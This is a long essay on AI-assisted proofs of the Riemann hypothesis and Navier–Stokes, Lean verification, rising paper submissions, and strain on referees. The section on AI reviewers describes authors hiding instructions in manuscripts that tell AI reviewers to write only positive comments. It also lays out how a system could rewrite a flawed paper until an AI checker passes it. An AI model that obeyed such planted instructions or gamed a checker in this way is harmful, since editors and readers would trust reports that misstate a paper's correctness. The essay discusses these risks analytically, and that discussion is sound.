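On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean code. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). At an hour and a half per page, one person would need nearly 190 years of full-time work to read it.

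Finding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude took months of repeated work guided by an expert, according to a Quanta Magazine article summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function's zeros. In Alpöge's account, described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler mathematical setting and steered Claude towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

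Some people were suspicious at first, because nobody could read the proof and Anthropic had gone public on the stock market the day before. Alpöge admitted that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive. Neither fact matters to a proof checker, and volunteers settled the question of correctness in about a day. In their joint statement of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" in the proof. They had worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

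1. **Is the formal statement right?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same export file, a plain record of every step. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, puts the code at 175,187 modules.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
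4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers written in different programming languages.

The volunteers ran the last check on the export file, not on Alpöge's code, so that malicious code hidden there could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, are formally proved not to accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) points out that Claude wrote con-leche. If con-leche had been the only checker, Claude would in effect have been checking its own work, but the official kernel and the third-party checkers gave the same answer.

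The community certified only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's main file has four more theorems, which extend the result to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He calls this extension the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a name that some mathematicians use for a broader claim.

### Why one statement took a day and another took weeks

The Lean communities confirmed the Riemann proof in a day, whereas the Yang–Mills committee needed weeks. Much of the difference lies in the statements. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is two lines long:

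```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

(The second line is split here to fit.) The statement is that the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s* only if the real part of *s* is 1/2, except for the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the function has no proper value. Mathematicians had agreed on this wording before Alpöge had a proof, so he could not have adjusted it to suit his argument. The Yang–Mills experts had no such statement and had to work out for themselves what would count.

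Agreeing on formal statements in advance, as Adamczewski and Bloom did for their Erdős test, would therefore reduce the work of expert checking for other famous problems too. But it works only for questions people have already thought to ask.

The check was also fast because this was the best-known open problem in mathematics, so dozens of people gave up a day and lent powerful computers. In the post that listed his four questions, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet systematically applied such tests to OpenAI's October papers, five weeks after their release.

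Another proof of the same hypothesis appeared on 20 November, when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without a machine. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. People had less reason to believe Masullo's proof, which they could read, than the other proof, which they could not.

### How well anyone understands the proof

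Two days after the announcement, Cornelißen wrote that nobody yet understood Alpöge's proof. The argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, so few people know enough to follow all of it. Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. Some of that work has begun. By December the number theorist Jack Thorne had given a talk on the proof at Cambridge, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the lecture theatre was packed.

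The Clay Mathematics Institute will not pay the $1 million soon, because its rules require formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge's proof met a strict standard of correctness in a day, but nobody has written a paper that a journal could publish.

Tao had discussed a situation like this with Patel in March. He thought a fully autonomous, one-shot approach was not the right one, and that people could study an incomprehensible proof after a machine found it.

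The way Alpöge found his proof supports Tao's preference for collaboration, since a human expert guided Claude for months. But a single prompt might also have worked, as it did for most of OpenAI's October results. Tao's remark was therefore too pessimistic as a general rule, even if it describes how Alpöge and Claude solved this problem.

It is too early to judge Tao's hope that people can learn from such a proof. One advantage of a Lean proof is that a reader can pick any lemma and see exactly what it depends on. Software can also look for parts the proof does not need. If the Riemann proof shrank as much as Anthropic's Fermat proof did on the second run, it would still have 2.4 million lines, roughly the size of Mathlib. A shorter proof would help, but somebody would still have to find the few ideas in it that other mathematicians could use. Torres reports that Tao now places the proof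 at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

OpenAI had announced its solution of another Millennium Prize problem on 8 September. The main dispute in that case was over where the ideas came from.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*

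Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (thickness), and *f* any external force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a singularity would mean the equations no longer described the fluid.

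The prize description lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space for A and in periodically repeating space for B. Under C and D, a singularity can form in those two settings when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the announced proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a spinning vortex shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

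The force makes the problem easier but not trivial. Anyone can invent a flow that speeds up without limit and then solve the equation for the force that would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too, which amounts to building the singularity into the force. OpenAI's system had to find a flow in which the equation's other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

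The proof does not show what happens to a fluid with no force on it. A and C could both be true, because A is only about unforced fluids. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* judged that the published papers narrowed the claim OpenAI had made to reporters. The papers still answer the official question, because the prize description explicitly allows a force.

Two other results, both about the Euler equations, appeared at almost the same time. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Viscosity tends to smooth out a flow, so a singularity should be easier to produce without it.

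| Equations | Outside force | Who announced a singularity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | smooth | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge | 7 September |
| Euler | none | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | smooth | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | none | nobody | – |

OpenAI's agents reached the Navier–Stokes result in about 88 hours. The group that found it had around 10,000 agents running at once and produced about 130 billion tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at the $50 per million tokens assumed for the Fermat proof. Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems after the Euler result, and passed useful findings between groups. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean proof. On these figures, finding the idea took more resources than checking it, the reverse of what Tao described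 in March.

### The dispute over sources

Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge is the number theorist who announced the Riemann proof in November. They built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the method of producing singularities with an outside force. Their forces were not completely smooth, and Buckmaster and Alpöge used language models to extend the method to smooth ones. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for the original ideas.

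Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their research direction and rushed to pursue it. He also asked whether private material from Codex, the OpenAI coding tool he had used for the project, could have played a part, though he did not claim to know that it had. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that he also accused the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck of pushing to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to make their conversations public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

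OpenAI gave a different account. It said it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It said that once it had a verified proof, it contacted them and offered to release the results together. It acknowledged that they were first to solve the forced Euler problem, but denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of their work before it was public. Scientific American reported that Bubeck told reporters the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reported that he also denied trying to deprive Alpöge of credit for his work and apologised for one remark.

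Nobody disputes that Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the forced Euler problem first, but it is unclear whether their work influenced OpenAI's proof. The public evidence is mixed. OpenAI also proved the unforced case of Euler, which they had not done, and this suggests that its system produced some ideas independently. But its Navier–Stokes proof uses a smooth force, as their Euler proof did. OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions of the prize problem, so some agents would have tried a force anyway.

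OpenAI's statements about user data also changed. It first wrote that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it later denied that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could have influenced the system "in any way, including training". Outsiders can rerun the Lean proof, but they would need access to the company's training records to check this claim.

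Even on OpenAI's account, the company benefited from its rivals, because it launched 88 hours of very expensive computing partly in response to a rumour that somebody had solved a famous problem. Such a rumour is evidence that the problem is within reach. Mathematicians have always picked up hints like this from colleagues, but they could rarely act on them within a week.

The three proofs left experts with different work to do:

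| | Yang–Mills existence | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes with a force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the proof | an internal OpenAI model | Alpöge and Claude | an internal OpenAI system directed by staff |
| Who or what checked it | Lean for the steps; five experts for the statement and credit | Lean and several other checkers, run by dozens of volunteers | Lean, using a formal proof by GPT-6 Astra |
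| How long that took | up to 30 days for the experts | about a day | 17 hours, including writing the formal proof |
| What remained unsettled | the mass gap; proper credit for earlier work | what the main ideas are and how to explain them | fluids with no outside force; whether rivals' work influenced the proof |

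## Journals and referees under more submissions

Dozens of volunteers checked the Riemann proof in a day, but an ordinary paper gets only one or two referees, and sometimes its editor can't find any. In March, Tao told Patel that AI-generated submissions were flooding many journals and overwhelming their reviewers. He was talking about all of science, and figures from other fields support his claim. Submissions in mathematics also grew faster than usual in 2025, but not enough to call it a flood.

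### New mathematics papers

Mathematicians usually post a paper on arXiv, a free online archive, around the time they send it to a journal, so the number of new papers there is a rough guide to how many the journals will receive. Volunteer moderators screen arXiv papers but do not referee them.

| October | Mathematics papers | Per weekday |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,931 | 127 |
| 2019 | 4,136 | 180 |
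| 2022 | 4,052 | 193 |
| 2023 | 4,493 | 204 |
| 2024 | 4,829 | 210 |
| 2025 | 5,424 | 236 |

The first three counts come from *Authors and titles for Oct 2014* and the same listings for October 2019 and October 2022. The next two come from *Article statistics for 2023* and *Article statistics for 2024*, and the last from *Authors and titles for October 2025*. The counts include papers that are mainly about another subject but are also listed under mathematics.

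The number of mathematics papers per weekday grew by about 5.3% a year from 2014 to 2022. Monthly totals make it look as if growth had stopped by October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, because that October had only 21 weekdays, two fewer than October 2019. In October 2025 the number per weekday was 5% above the 225 that the earlier growth rate would have produced. All of that excess came in the final year, since October 2024 was still slightly below the old trend. *Authors and titles for December 2025* lists 5,171 papers, against 4,483 a year earlier, a similar rise of 10% per weekday.

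Some apparent surges are counting errors. The Substack writer paulgp warns that sorting arXiv papers by the date of their last update inflates the counts for recent months. The counts above use the month each paper first appeared.

The archive as a whole has grown much faster. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Submissions therefore grew about 10% a year for the first eight years and 40% a year for the next two. Only about 18% of the papers in September 2024 were in mathematics, so the total could double without much change in mathematics. According to Avasthi (2026), submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years.

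But the mathematics counts end in December 2025 and so miss the months when a flood was most likely, since the archive's total first passed 30,000 a month in March 2026. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, describes what may have been the start of one. In summer 2026, Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which was more than a century old, with a counterexample that is easy to check by hand. Within a week, tens of sequel papers appeared, many of them written faster with AI. Weinreich also describes an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, in which an AI system called Danus solved the same problem as Cheng's finished but unreleased combinatorics paper and wrote an equivalent proof without access to it. If a system can produce a typical specialist paper, the supply of papers no longer depends on how fast mathematicians write.

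### Journals in other fields

Journals that use the ScholarOne submission system received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. These figures cover all fields and come from The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026). *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) reports that the machine learning journal TMLR used to take about 60 days to receive 500 submissions and by June took 19.

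Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, rose 42% after ChatGPT came out. Its editors studied 6,957 submissions and found that papers with heavier AI use were less well written and rejected more often, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review*. Similar figures for mathematics journals are hard to find, as are their recent rejection rates and refereeing times. Tao's claim that reviewers are overwhelmed is therefore well supported for some other fields but largely untested for mathematics.

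Estimates of AI use do not settle the question either. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) finds that the estimated rate of LLM-written content in ordinary computer science papers rose from 6.2% in 2023 to 18.9% in 2025, and that mathematics shows the same upward pattern. But another detector, in a study summarised by NeuronFeed, flagged 65% of computer science papers and only 0.7% of mathematics papers. It also flagged 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT existed, presumably all false alarms. The detector may work badly on text full of equations.

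Neither method tests whether a proof is correct, which a referee needs to know. A detector may flag a sound proof because a mathematician asked a model to correct the English, and may miss a model's faulty proof that someone has rewritten by hand.

### New rules

arXiv first acted on computer science, where it began to require that a journal or conference accept review articles and position papers before authors could post them. In May 2026 it announced a penalty for all fields, a one-year ban for authors who post LLM output that they clearly have not checked. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of the evidence arXiv looks for, such as references to papers that don't exist or a model's leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The reasoning, as The Aperiodical quotes it, is that after such a lapse "we can't trust anything in the paper".

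This rule catches carelessness more easily than bad mathematics. In the First Proof test, ChatGPT wrongly attributed a theorem to a real paper by Larry Guth, an error that a search for non-existent papers would have missed. Careless citation is also older than LLMs. Tao told Patel about a study that traced typing errors copied between reference lists to estimate how often authors cite papers without checking them.

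After a one-year arXiv ban, an author must get each new paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it there, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The rule protects arXiv's moderators by sending the author's later papers to referees, who are also short of time.

The ban did not stop the growth. By September, submissions were generating almost 9,000 support tickets a month, more than one for every five papers. On 1 October arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

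Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to show that the limit failed, since submissions might have risen more without it. But such a limit can reduce the total only modestly. Suppose 95% of submitters post one paper a month and 5% post four. A limit of two then cuts the total by about 9%, and new submitters could offset that within a few months.

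Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. Under Tao's February model, a limit that removes good and bad papers in equal proportion would also reduce the number of good ideas without changing the signal-to-noise ratio. The limit would improve the literature only if the most prolific submitters write worse papers than average, or if moderators use the time they save to screen better.

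The mathematical societies have mostly relied on recommendations. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, has 23 of them. As Tao quotes it, the declaration asks authors to:

- include a section that discloses their use of AI and other software
- give precise and complete references
- provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate"

The declaration also asks referees to disclose how they used AI and to take responsibility for their recommendations. Many journals have their own guidelines. Tao followed its advice in his August essay, where he disclosed that AI had searched the literature, made diagrams, completed text and converted his lecture slides into a paper.

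Disclosure depends on honesty, and Tao most wants to avoid authors using AI secretly for fear of criticism. Weinreich proposes reserving some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI and giving AI-free papers more weight in promotion, which could increase that risk. A request for formal proofs depends less on honesty, since anyone can check them by running Lean. Such a request would have been unreasonable for most papers in March, but formalizing has since become much easier. Nobody seems to have measured whether the declaration has changed what authors do.

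### Why the strain falls on referees

arXiv records the date of every version of a paper, so an author can establish priority on the day of posting. The referee who later spends days on the paper is normally unpaid and anonymous. Tao said in the interview that he often writes blog posts when he is avoiding something less pleasant, such as a referee report.

Mathematics was short of referees before AI. Weinreich writes that editors often struggle to find even one referee for excellent work. Suppose a field receives 100 papers a month and its referees can handle exactly 100. If submissions rise to 112 and the referees' capacity to 105, the backlog grows by seven papers a month, or 84 in a year. Growth of 12%, which mathematics had in the year to October 2025, could therefore be enough to overload referees and cause delays.

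Faster writing also changes which papers are worth submitting. Suppose a publication is worth 100 hours of work to an author, and a weak paper has a 2% chance of acceptance. The expected gain is two hours, so the paper isn't worth writing if it takes fifty hours, but it is if a model can produce it in one. The paper still takes as long to referee. Tired referees also make more mistakes, which raises the chance that a weak paper is accepted and encourages people to submit more of them. Jessica reports that people call this the "review death spiral".

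A bad paper can take a while to recognise. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, Balzer (2026) describes several she had to review in programming-language theory. They were well written and included formal rules and proof sketches, but they made no sense as a whole. She thought it was obvious that AI had written them, but she had no proof.

Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for refereeing and exposition, and less for being first. Weinreich doubts that this can work for large numbers of AI-written papers, because checking them "doesn't sound prestigious. It sounds boring." Weinreich instead proposes letting anyone who shows an author's level of understanding of a paper become its co-owner, even after publication. That would reward readers, but testing their understanding could take as long as teaching a graduate course, so it would suit a few important papers better than thousands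 of ordinary ones.

Money is a simpler incentive. Weinreich reports that donations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to First Proof went towards research grants for its referees. The project found thirty experts for two days of marking, although payment was surely not the only reason they came. Weinreich objects that the companies were in effect funding the people who graded their products. Journals could avoid that conflict by paying referees from submission fees, but the fees would exclude some mathematicians without grants.

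Another way to find reviewers is to require authors to referee, as the machine learning conference ICML does. In March 2026 it rejected about 500 submissions because the reviewers attached to them had broken a promise not to use AI, according to *AI's latest casualty*. People who are required to review may have a model do it, even when the rules forbid it.

### AI reviewers

A model can read a paper within minutes, even a dull one. In March, Tao said he and AI tools were catching each other's errors on small tasks, and called it "about a tie". In November, readers using AI quickly found problems in Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis. In *What to do about AI referee reports*, the economist Gans recommends running a paper through a good AI reviewer before submission, which saves the author and the referees time.

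AI reviewers have been less reliable at certifying that proofs are correct. Most of the answers that passed the built-in verifier in DeepMind's Erdős sweep were fundamentally flawed. Models have improved greatly since then, but in First Proof's October test, two of the five answers that Siege chose to submit were still wrong. These systems were checking their own work, which may be harder than checking someone else's. A model finds more errors when it checks a proof in small blocks, as in the separate test on First Proof answers.

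An AI reviewer's report of an error is also easier to check than a report that there are none. An author can check in minutes whether a lemma fails for *n* = 3, but the only way to confirm that a paper has no errors is to referee it. An AI reviewer can therefore save a lot of work by finding faults, even when nobody should trust its approval.

In August, Tao suggested that journals could use AI to flag papers with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. But he believed they would still need human referees. One reason is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Tao thinks generative AI is especially likely to cause this, because it optimises for the appearance of a good answer.

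Suppose an AI reviewer catches a certain flaw 90% of the time, and an author's system keeps rewriting the paper, without fixing the flaw, until a version passes. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The editor would then receive a flawed paper with the same clean report that an honest author would get by using the reviewer's comments to repair the proof.

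Some authors have put an instruction in their manuscripts telling AI reviewers to give only positive comments. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) defends this as a way to catch referees who don't do their own reading. The same instruction would work just as well against a journal that openly relied on AI.

A confident "standard argument" in the right place can fool human referees too. But an author can't try twenty versions on the same referee in an afternoon. Private tests that change often would make an AI reviewer harder to game, though authors could still practise on similar models.

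Goodhart's law is a much weaker objection to Lean. If a person has checked the formal statement and the axioms, a sound kernel will still reject a false proof after twenty rewrites. If a paper has a complete formal proof, a journal could therefore ask referees to check only the formal statement, not the steps, and to judge the result's novelty and importance.

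## Tao's comparison of AI with the automobile

Submission limits, AI screeners and Lean checks help existing journals cope with more papers. In March, Tao doubted that patching the old system would be enough. In his Mastodon thread of 18 March, he compared AI and formalization with the automobile, and the institutions of mathematics with the streets that cars first drove on. He had already made the comparison at a UCLA event two weeks earlier. In OpenAI's transcript of the event, *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), he says that "roads are still built for people on horses, and we now have automobiles".

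### The thread and the May version

Tao began the thread by describing how the automobile changed cities. City streets were narrow and suited people, horses and carriages. Cars, buses and trams were faster than anything before them, but they clogged the streets and crowded out pedestrians. Cities then built roads, railways and freeways only for vehicles. These made long journeys quick, but they also brought sprawl, congestion, environmental damage and the loss of walkable districts. People realised only late that cities needed planning and traffic rules to let both drivers and pedestrians get around, and that better cars and more demolition would not be enough.

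He then applied the comparison to mathematics, where journals, conferences, mentoring and citations correspond to the old streets. According to The Decoder's summary of the rest of the thread, someone who slowly proves a theorem also gains expertise, explores the surrounding area, notices new questions and records instructive dead ends. An AI-assisted proof can go straight from hypothesis to result without any of this. Such a proof often doesn't suit a journal, because readers expect an account of how the author reached the result. Tao likened upgrading AI models until they produce publishable papers to refitting cars for streets designed for people.

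Tao wanted new infrastructure for machines alongside the old. He gave two examples: large sets of problems whose solutions a proof assistant checks, and libraries of rough, automatically generated proofs that people then improve. He also suggested a discipline of "AI planning", modelled on urban planning, to keep mathematics "walkable". daily.dev, a site that summarises posts for programmers, reports that some replies questioned the limits of the analogy and asked mathematicians to analyse AI formally instead of speculating about society.

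In his Stanford talk in May, Tao said that faster and more efficient cars can make traffic worse and may even reduce the capacity of the whole network. Getting one person from A to B quickly is a different problem from moving a population. He also proposed dividing mathematics into parts with unrestricted AI use, parts with some, and parts that are "pedestrian only".

### What is scarce in mathematics

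Referees' attention is the closest match to road space, and faster writing could reduce what a field gets done. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a field's referees have 100 hours a month. A first look at a paper takes one hour, and a full report on a paper that deserves one takes nine more.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and a Lean requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 20 | 60 | 60 |
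| Wrong papers rejected by Lean | – | – | 30 |
| Papers that deserve a full report | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Hours spent on first looks | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Full reports completed | 8 | 4 | 7 |

AI adds two good papers, but referees write half as many full reports because they spend most of their time on first looks. Lean recovers much of the loss but can't recover all of it, because 20 of the remaining papers are correct but not worth a report.

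Credit is scarce too, since mathematicians give most of it to whoever proves a theorem first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis says one of his definitions became the "magic ingredient" in his solution of a classical conjecture. The solution permanently raised his standing, although he thinks the definition was the better work. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues similarly that what machines now produce was always the residue of mathematical work rather than its product, and that mathematicians had confused the two long before AI. If they are right, AI is taking over the part of the job that mathematicians had given too much credit.

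Mathematics differs from a city short of land because mathematicians can change how they distribute credit. According to *Math after AI* (2026), scientific communities have valued different activities over the centuries, and theorem proving is the prized activity in mathematics only "these days".

Approachable problems are harder to replace. Students and amateurs learn on them, and each can be solved for the first time only once. At the UCLA event, Tao said he wanted mathematicians to release many more of the questions they care about. He imagined that, given a hundred problems, an AI system might solve 10% and a high-school student another 5%. He pointed out that amateurs had also solved many of the Erdős problems, some of them without AI. But a larger supply helps students only if AI doesn't solve all of the problems first, and by the end of 2026 a leading model could probably have solved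 far more than 10% of such a list.

### Whether more capacity relieves congestion

The best-known evidence on adding roads comes from *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), in which the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner compared the length of roads in American cities with the distance people drove. Cities tend to build roads where they expect traffic, so a simple correlation would be weak evidence that roads cause driving. They therefore used a 1947 highway plan, old railway lines and explorers' routes to isolate differences in road length that were unrelated to recent traffic. They found that 10% more lanes of interstate highway in a city led to about 10% more driving on those highways, which left the lanes as crowded as before.

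The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, from trucks and from people who moved to the city. Little of it came from other roads. A likely explanation is that delay keeps some drivers at home. A new lane shortens the delay, so more of them drive until the road is almost as slow as before.

This would happen in mathematics if quicker decisions led authors to submit papers that they would otherwise have left unsubmitted. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it is plausible for journals, since a young mathematician who needs a publication before applying for a job cares how long a decision takes.

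It is less plausible for AI proofs on the Erdős site. A driver has to sit in the traffic jam, but someone who posts a proof has already claimed the credit and can do something else while the proof waits. The backlog there had grown from one or two entries to about twenty by May, so the wait evidently did not deter many people. If people post regardless of the wait, shortening it won't attract many more of them, so extra readers would reduce the backlog. But the backlog would still grow whenever proofs arrived faster than people read them.

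*Even more on AI and math*, a researcher's blog post, suggests that mathematics may need more people just to keep up with AI. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, also expects a shortage of people in every industry. More readers would help, but each takes years to train. In First Proof's tests, the computing cost of ten answers from OpenAI's model fell by about 70% in four months.

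Cities can also charge for road use. Donnelly, who blogs about cities, argues that the only proven solution to congestion is to move people to more efficient transport, above all mass transit, and that charging drivers is one of the most effective ways to do this. Duranton and Turner found no evidence that public transport reduced driving, which casts doubt on the first claim and strengthens the case for charging.

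Requiring a Lean proof before anyone looks at a submission works partly like a toll, because it shifts some of the work of checking from the reader to the submitter. Tao suggested such a filter for the Erdős site in May and called it only a partial solution. The toll has also become very cheap. At the per-line costs of the two small formalizations from the spring, the formal proof for problem 1196 would have cost about $2,400 or $12,000. At the rate estimated for Anthropic's Fermat agents, it would cost $80. These projects are too different for a precise comparison, but the price now probably deters few people. The requirement still filters out wrong proofs, but it doesn't compensate readers for the hours of checking that remain, as a road toll can help fund the road.

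### How proofs differ from cars

A car takes up road space whether or not its trip is important, but a proof takes up attention only when somebody decides to look at it, so a million unread proofs in an archive need not delay anyone. Delays arise where people feel obliged to look, as referees do. A car journey also benefits mainly the people in the car, whereas everyone can use a proof indefinitely once somebody has explained it well.

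Machines can also sort proofs, though they can judge whether a proof is correct with far more certainty than whether it is interesting. At the UCLA event, Tao proposed as a rule of thumb that the amount of automation people can use before the output becomes slop is roughly proportional to how strict the verification is. This rule would put the freeways where a machine can check the results, and not around definitions and conjectures, which planners couldn't work out from the automobile comparison alone.

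Cars cannot build roads, but AI systems can do some of the equivalent work in mathematics, such as finding earlier literature or rewriting an awkward argument. Tao said in May that asking another model to improve the exposition of a proof "helps a little". The models have improved since then, so explanation may be a less fixed bottleneck than the width of a street.

### Freeways

In 2024, about eighteen months before he made the comparison, Tao started the Equational Theories Project, his main example of mathematics built for machines. It studied laws that an operation on two elements can obey. The commutative law, *x*∘*y* = *y*∘*x*, does not imply the associative law, (*x*∘*y*)∘*z* = *x*∘(*y*∘*z*). If *x*∘*y* is the average of *x* and *y*, the order doesn't matter, but (0∘0)∘4 = 2 and 0∘(0∘4) = 1. The project took about 4,700 laws and tried to determine, for each of the 22 million ordered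 pairs, whether the first law implies the second.

The participants answered all the questions within about three months and formalized the answers in Lean. Traditional theorem provers, which are much older and cheaper to run than LLMs, settled about 95% of them. Other methods brought the total above 99%, and people had to work out around 100 very hard cases. A public dashboard showed how many questions remained, and each volunteer could claim a group of related ones.

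Tao said frontier models could now answer 99.9% of these questions with Lean proofs, but took half an hour on each. All 22 million would take 11 million hours, or about 1,250 years for one system running continuously. If the old provers settled their 95% first, the rest would take 63 years. He therefore advised starting with the tools that use the fewest resources and saving frontier models and human experts for what is left. This advice is a practical response to the March claim, because it assumes that even machine-generated ideas take resources to produce.

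The Simons Foundation then sponsored another contest based on the answers. A small open model asked to reply only true or false to one of the 22 million questions was right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Contestants wrote a one-page "cheat sheet" to help such models, and the best sheets raised the models' accuracy to between 80% and 90%. In the next stage, contestants submitted programs that also had to supply a Lean proof or disproof.

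These projects resemble the earlier Polymath projects, in which a dozen or more mathematicians worked on a problem together through blogs and wikis. The best-known began in 2013, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. In about a year, Polymath participants and others reduced that number to 246. The task suited a large group because success was easy to measure, the work could be divided and partial progress was useful. But moderators had to read and check hundreds of comments by hand, and Tao thinks the projects faded for that reason. Lean now does part of this work.

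He also sees room for separate lanes within ordinary number theory. Some results contain explicit constants, and improving one constant should improve others, as changing one cell in a spreadsheet updates the rest. People find this work tedious, and it often leads to no new discovery. A project at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics is building a network of these linked results. In February, Tao reported that verifying in Lean that ln 2 is 0.693147 to six decimal places was surprisingly laborious, so the project revived the logarithm table, a seventeenth-century tool. Lean checks the table once, and every other file can use it.

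Some projects from later in 2026 match proposals Tao made in March. Adamczewski and Bloom's test of 68 Erdős conjectures was a problem set with machine-checked answers. OpenAI's manuscripts resemble the library of rough proofs he proposed, because a site that Nellore and colleagues started in October invites people to improve them, though Lean had checked fewer than half of the main results.

Tao's worry about incentives after a "merely true" formalization is also a serious objection to such a library. He added in May that people who write a better version may be tempted to copy pieces of the messy one. A library of rough proofs could therefore discourage the refinement it depends on, unless mathematicians start to reward that work. Such a library makes most sense for results that nobody would have written up well anyway.

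### Pedestrian-only areas

In May, Tao compared two websites' policies on AI and described a trade-off between them. The Erdős site welcomes some kinds of AI contribution and had gained many solutions, but had also developed a traffic jam. MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, has a much more restrictive policy and had seen neither effect.

The contrast fits his argument, but the sites differ in other ways. The Erdős site lists famous-sounding problems and changes a problem's label when somebody solves it. This gives AI users a clear target, and solving one brings publicity that most MathOverflow questions don't. Activity on the Erdős site also rises and falls without a change of policy. In February, after about two hectic months, submissions dropped almost to zero within a week. Tao suggested three possible reasons: media attention had faded, the easy problems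 had run out, or the new First Proof challenge was absorbing the enthusiasts. If the challenge was the reason, it temporarily diverted submissions from the site, as a bypass diverts cars from a town.

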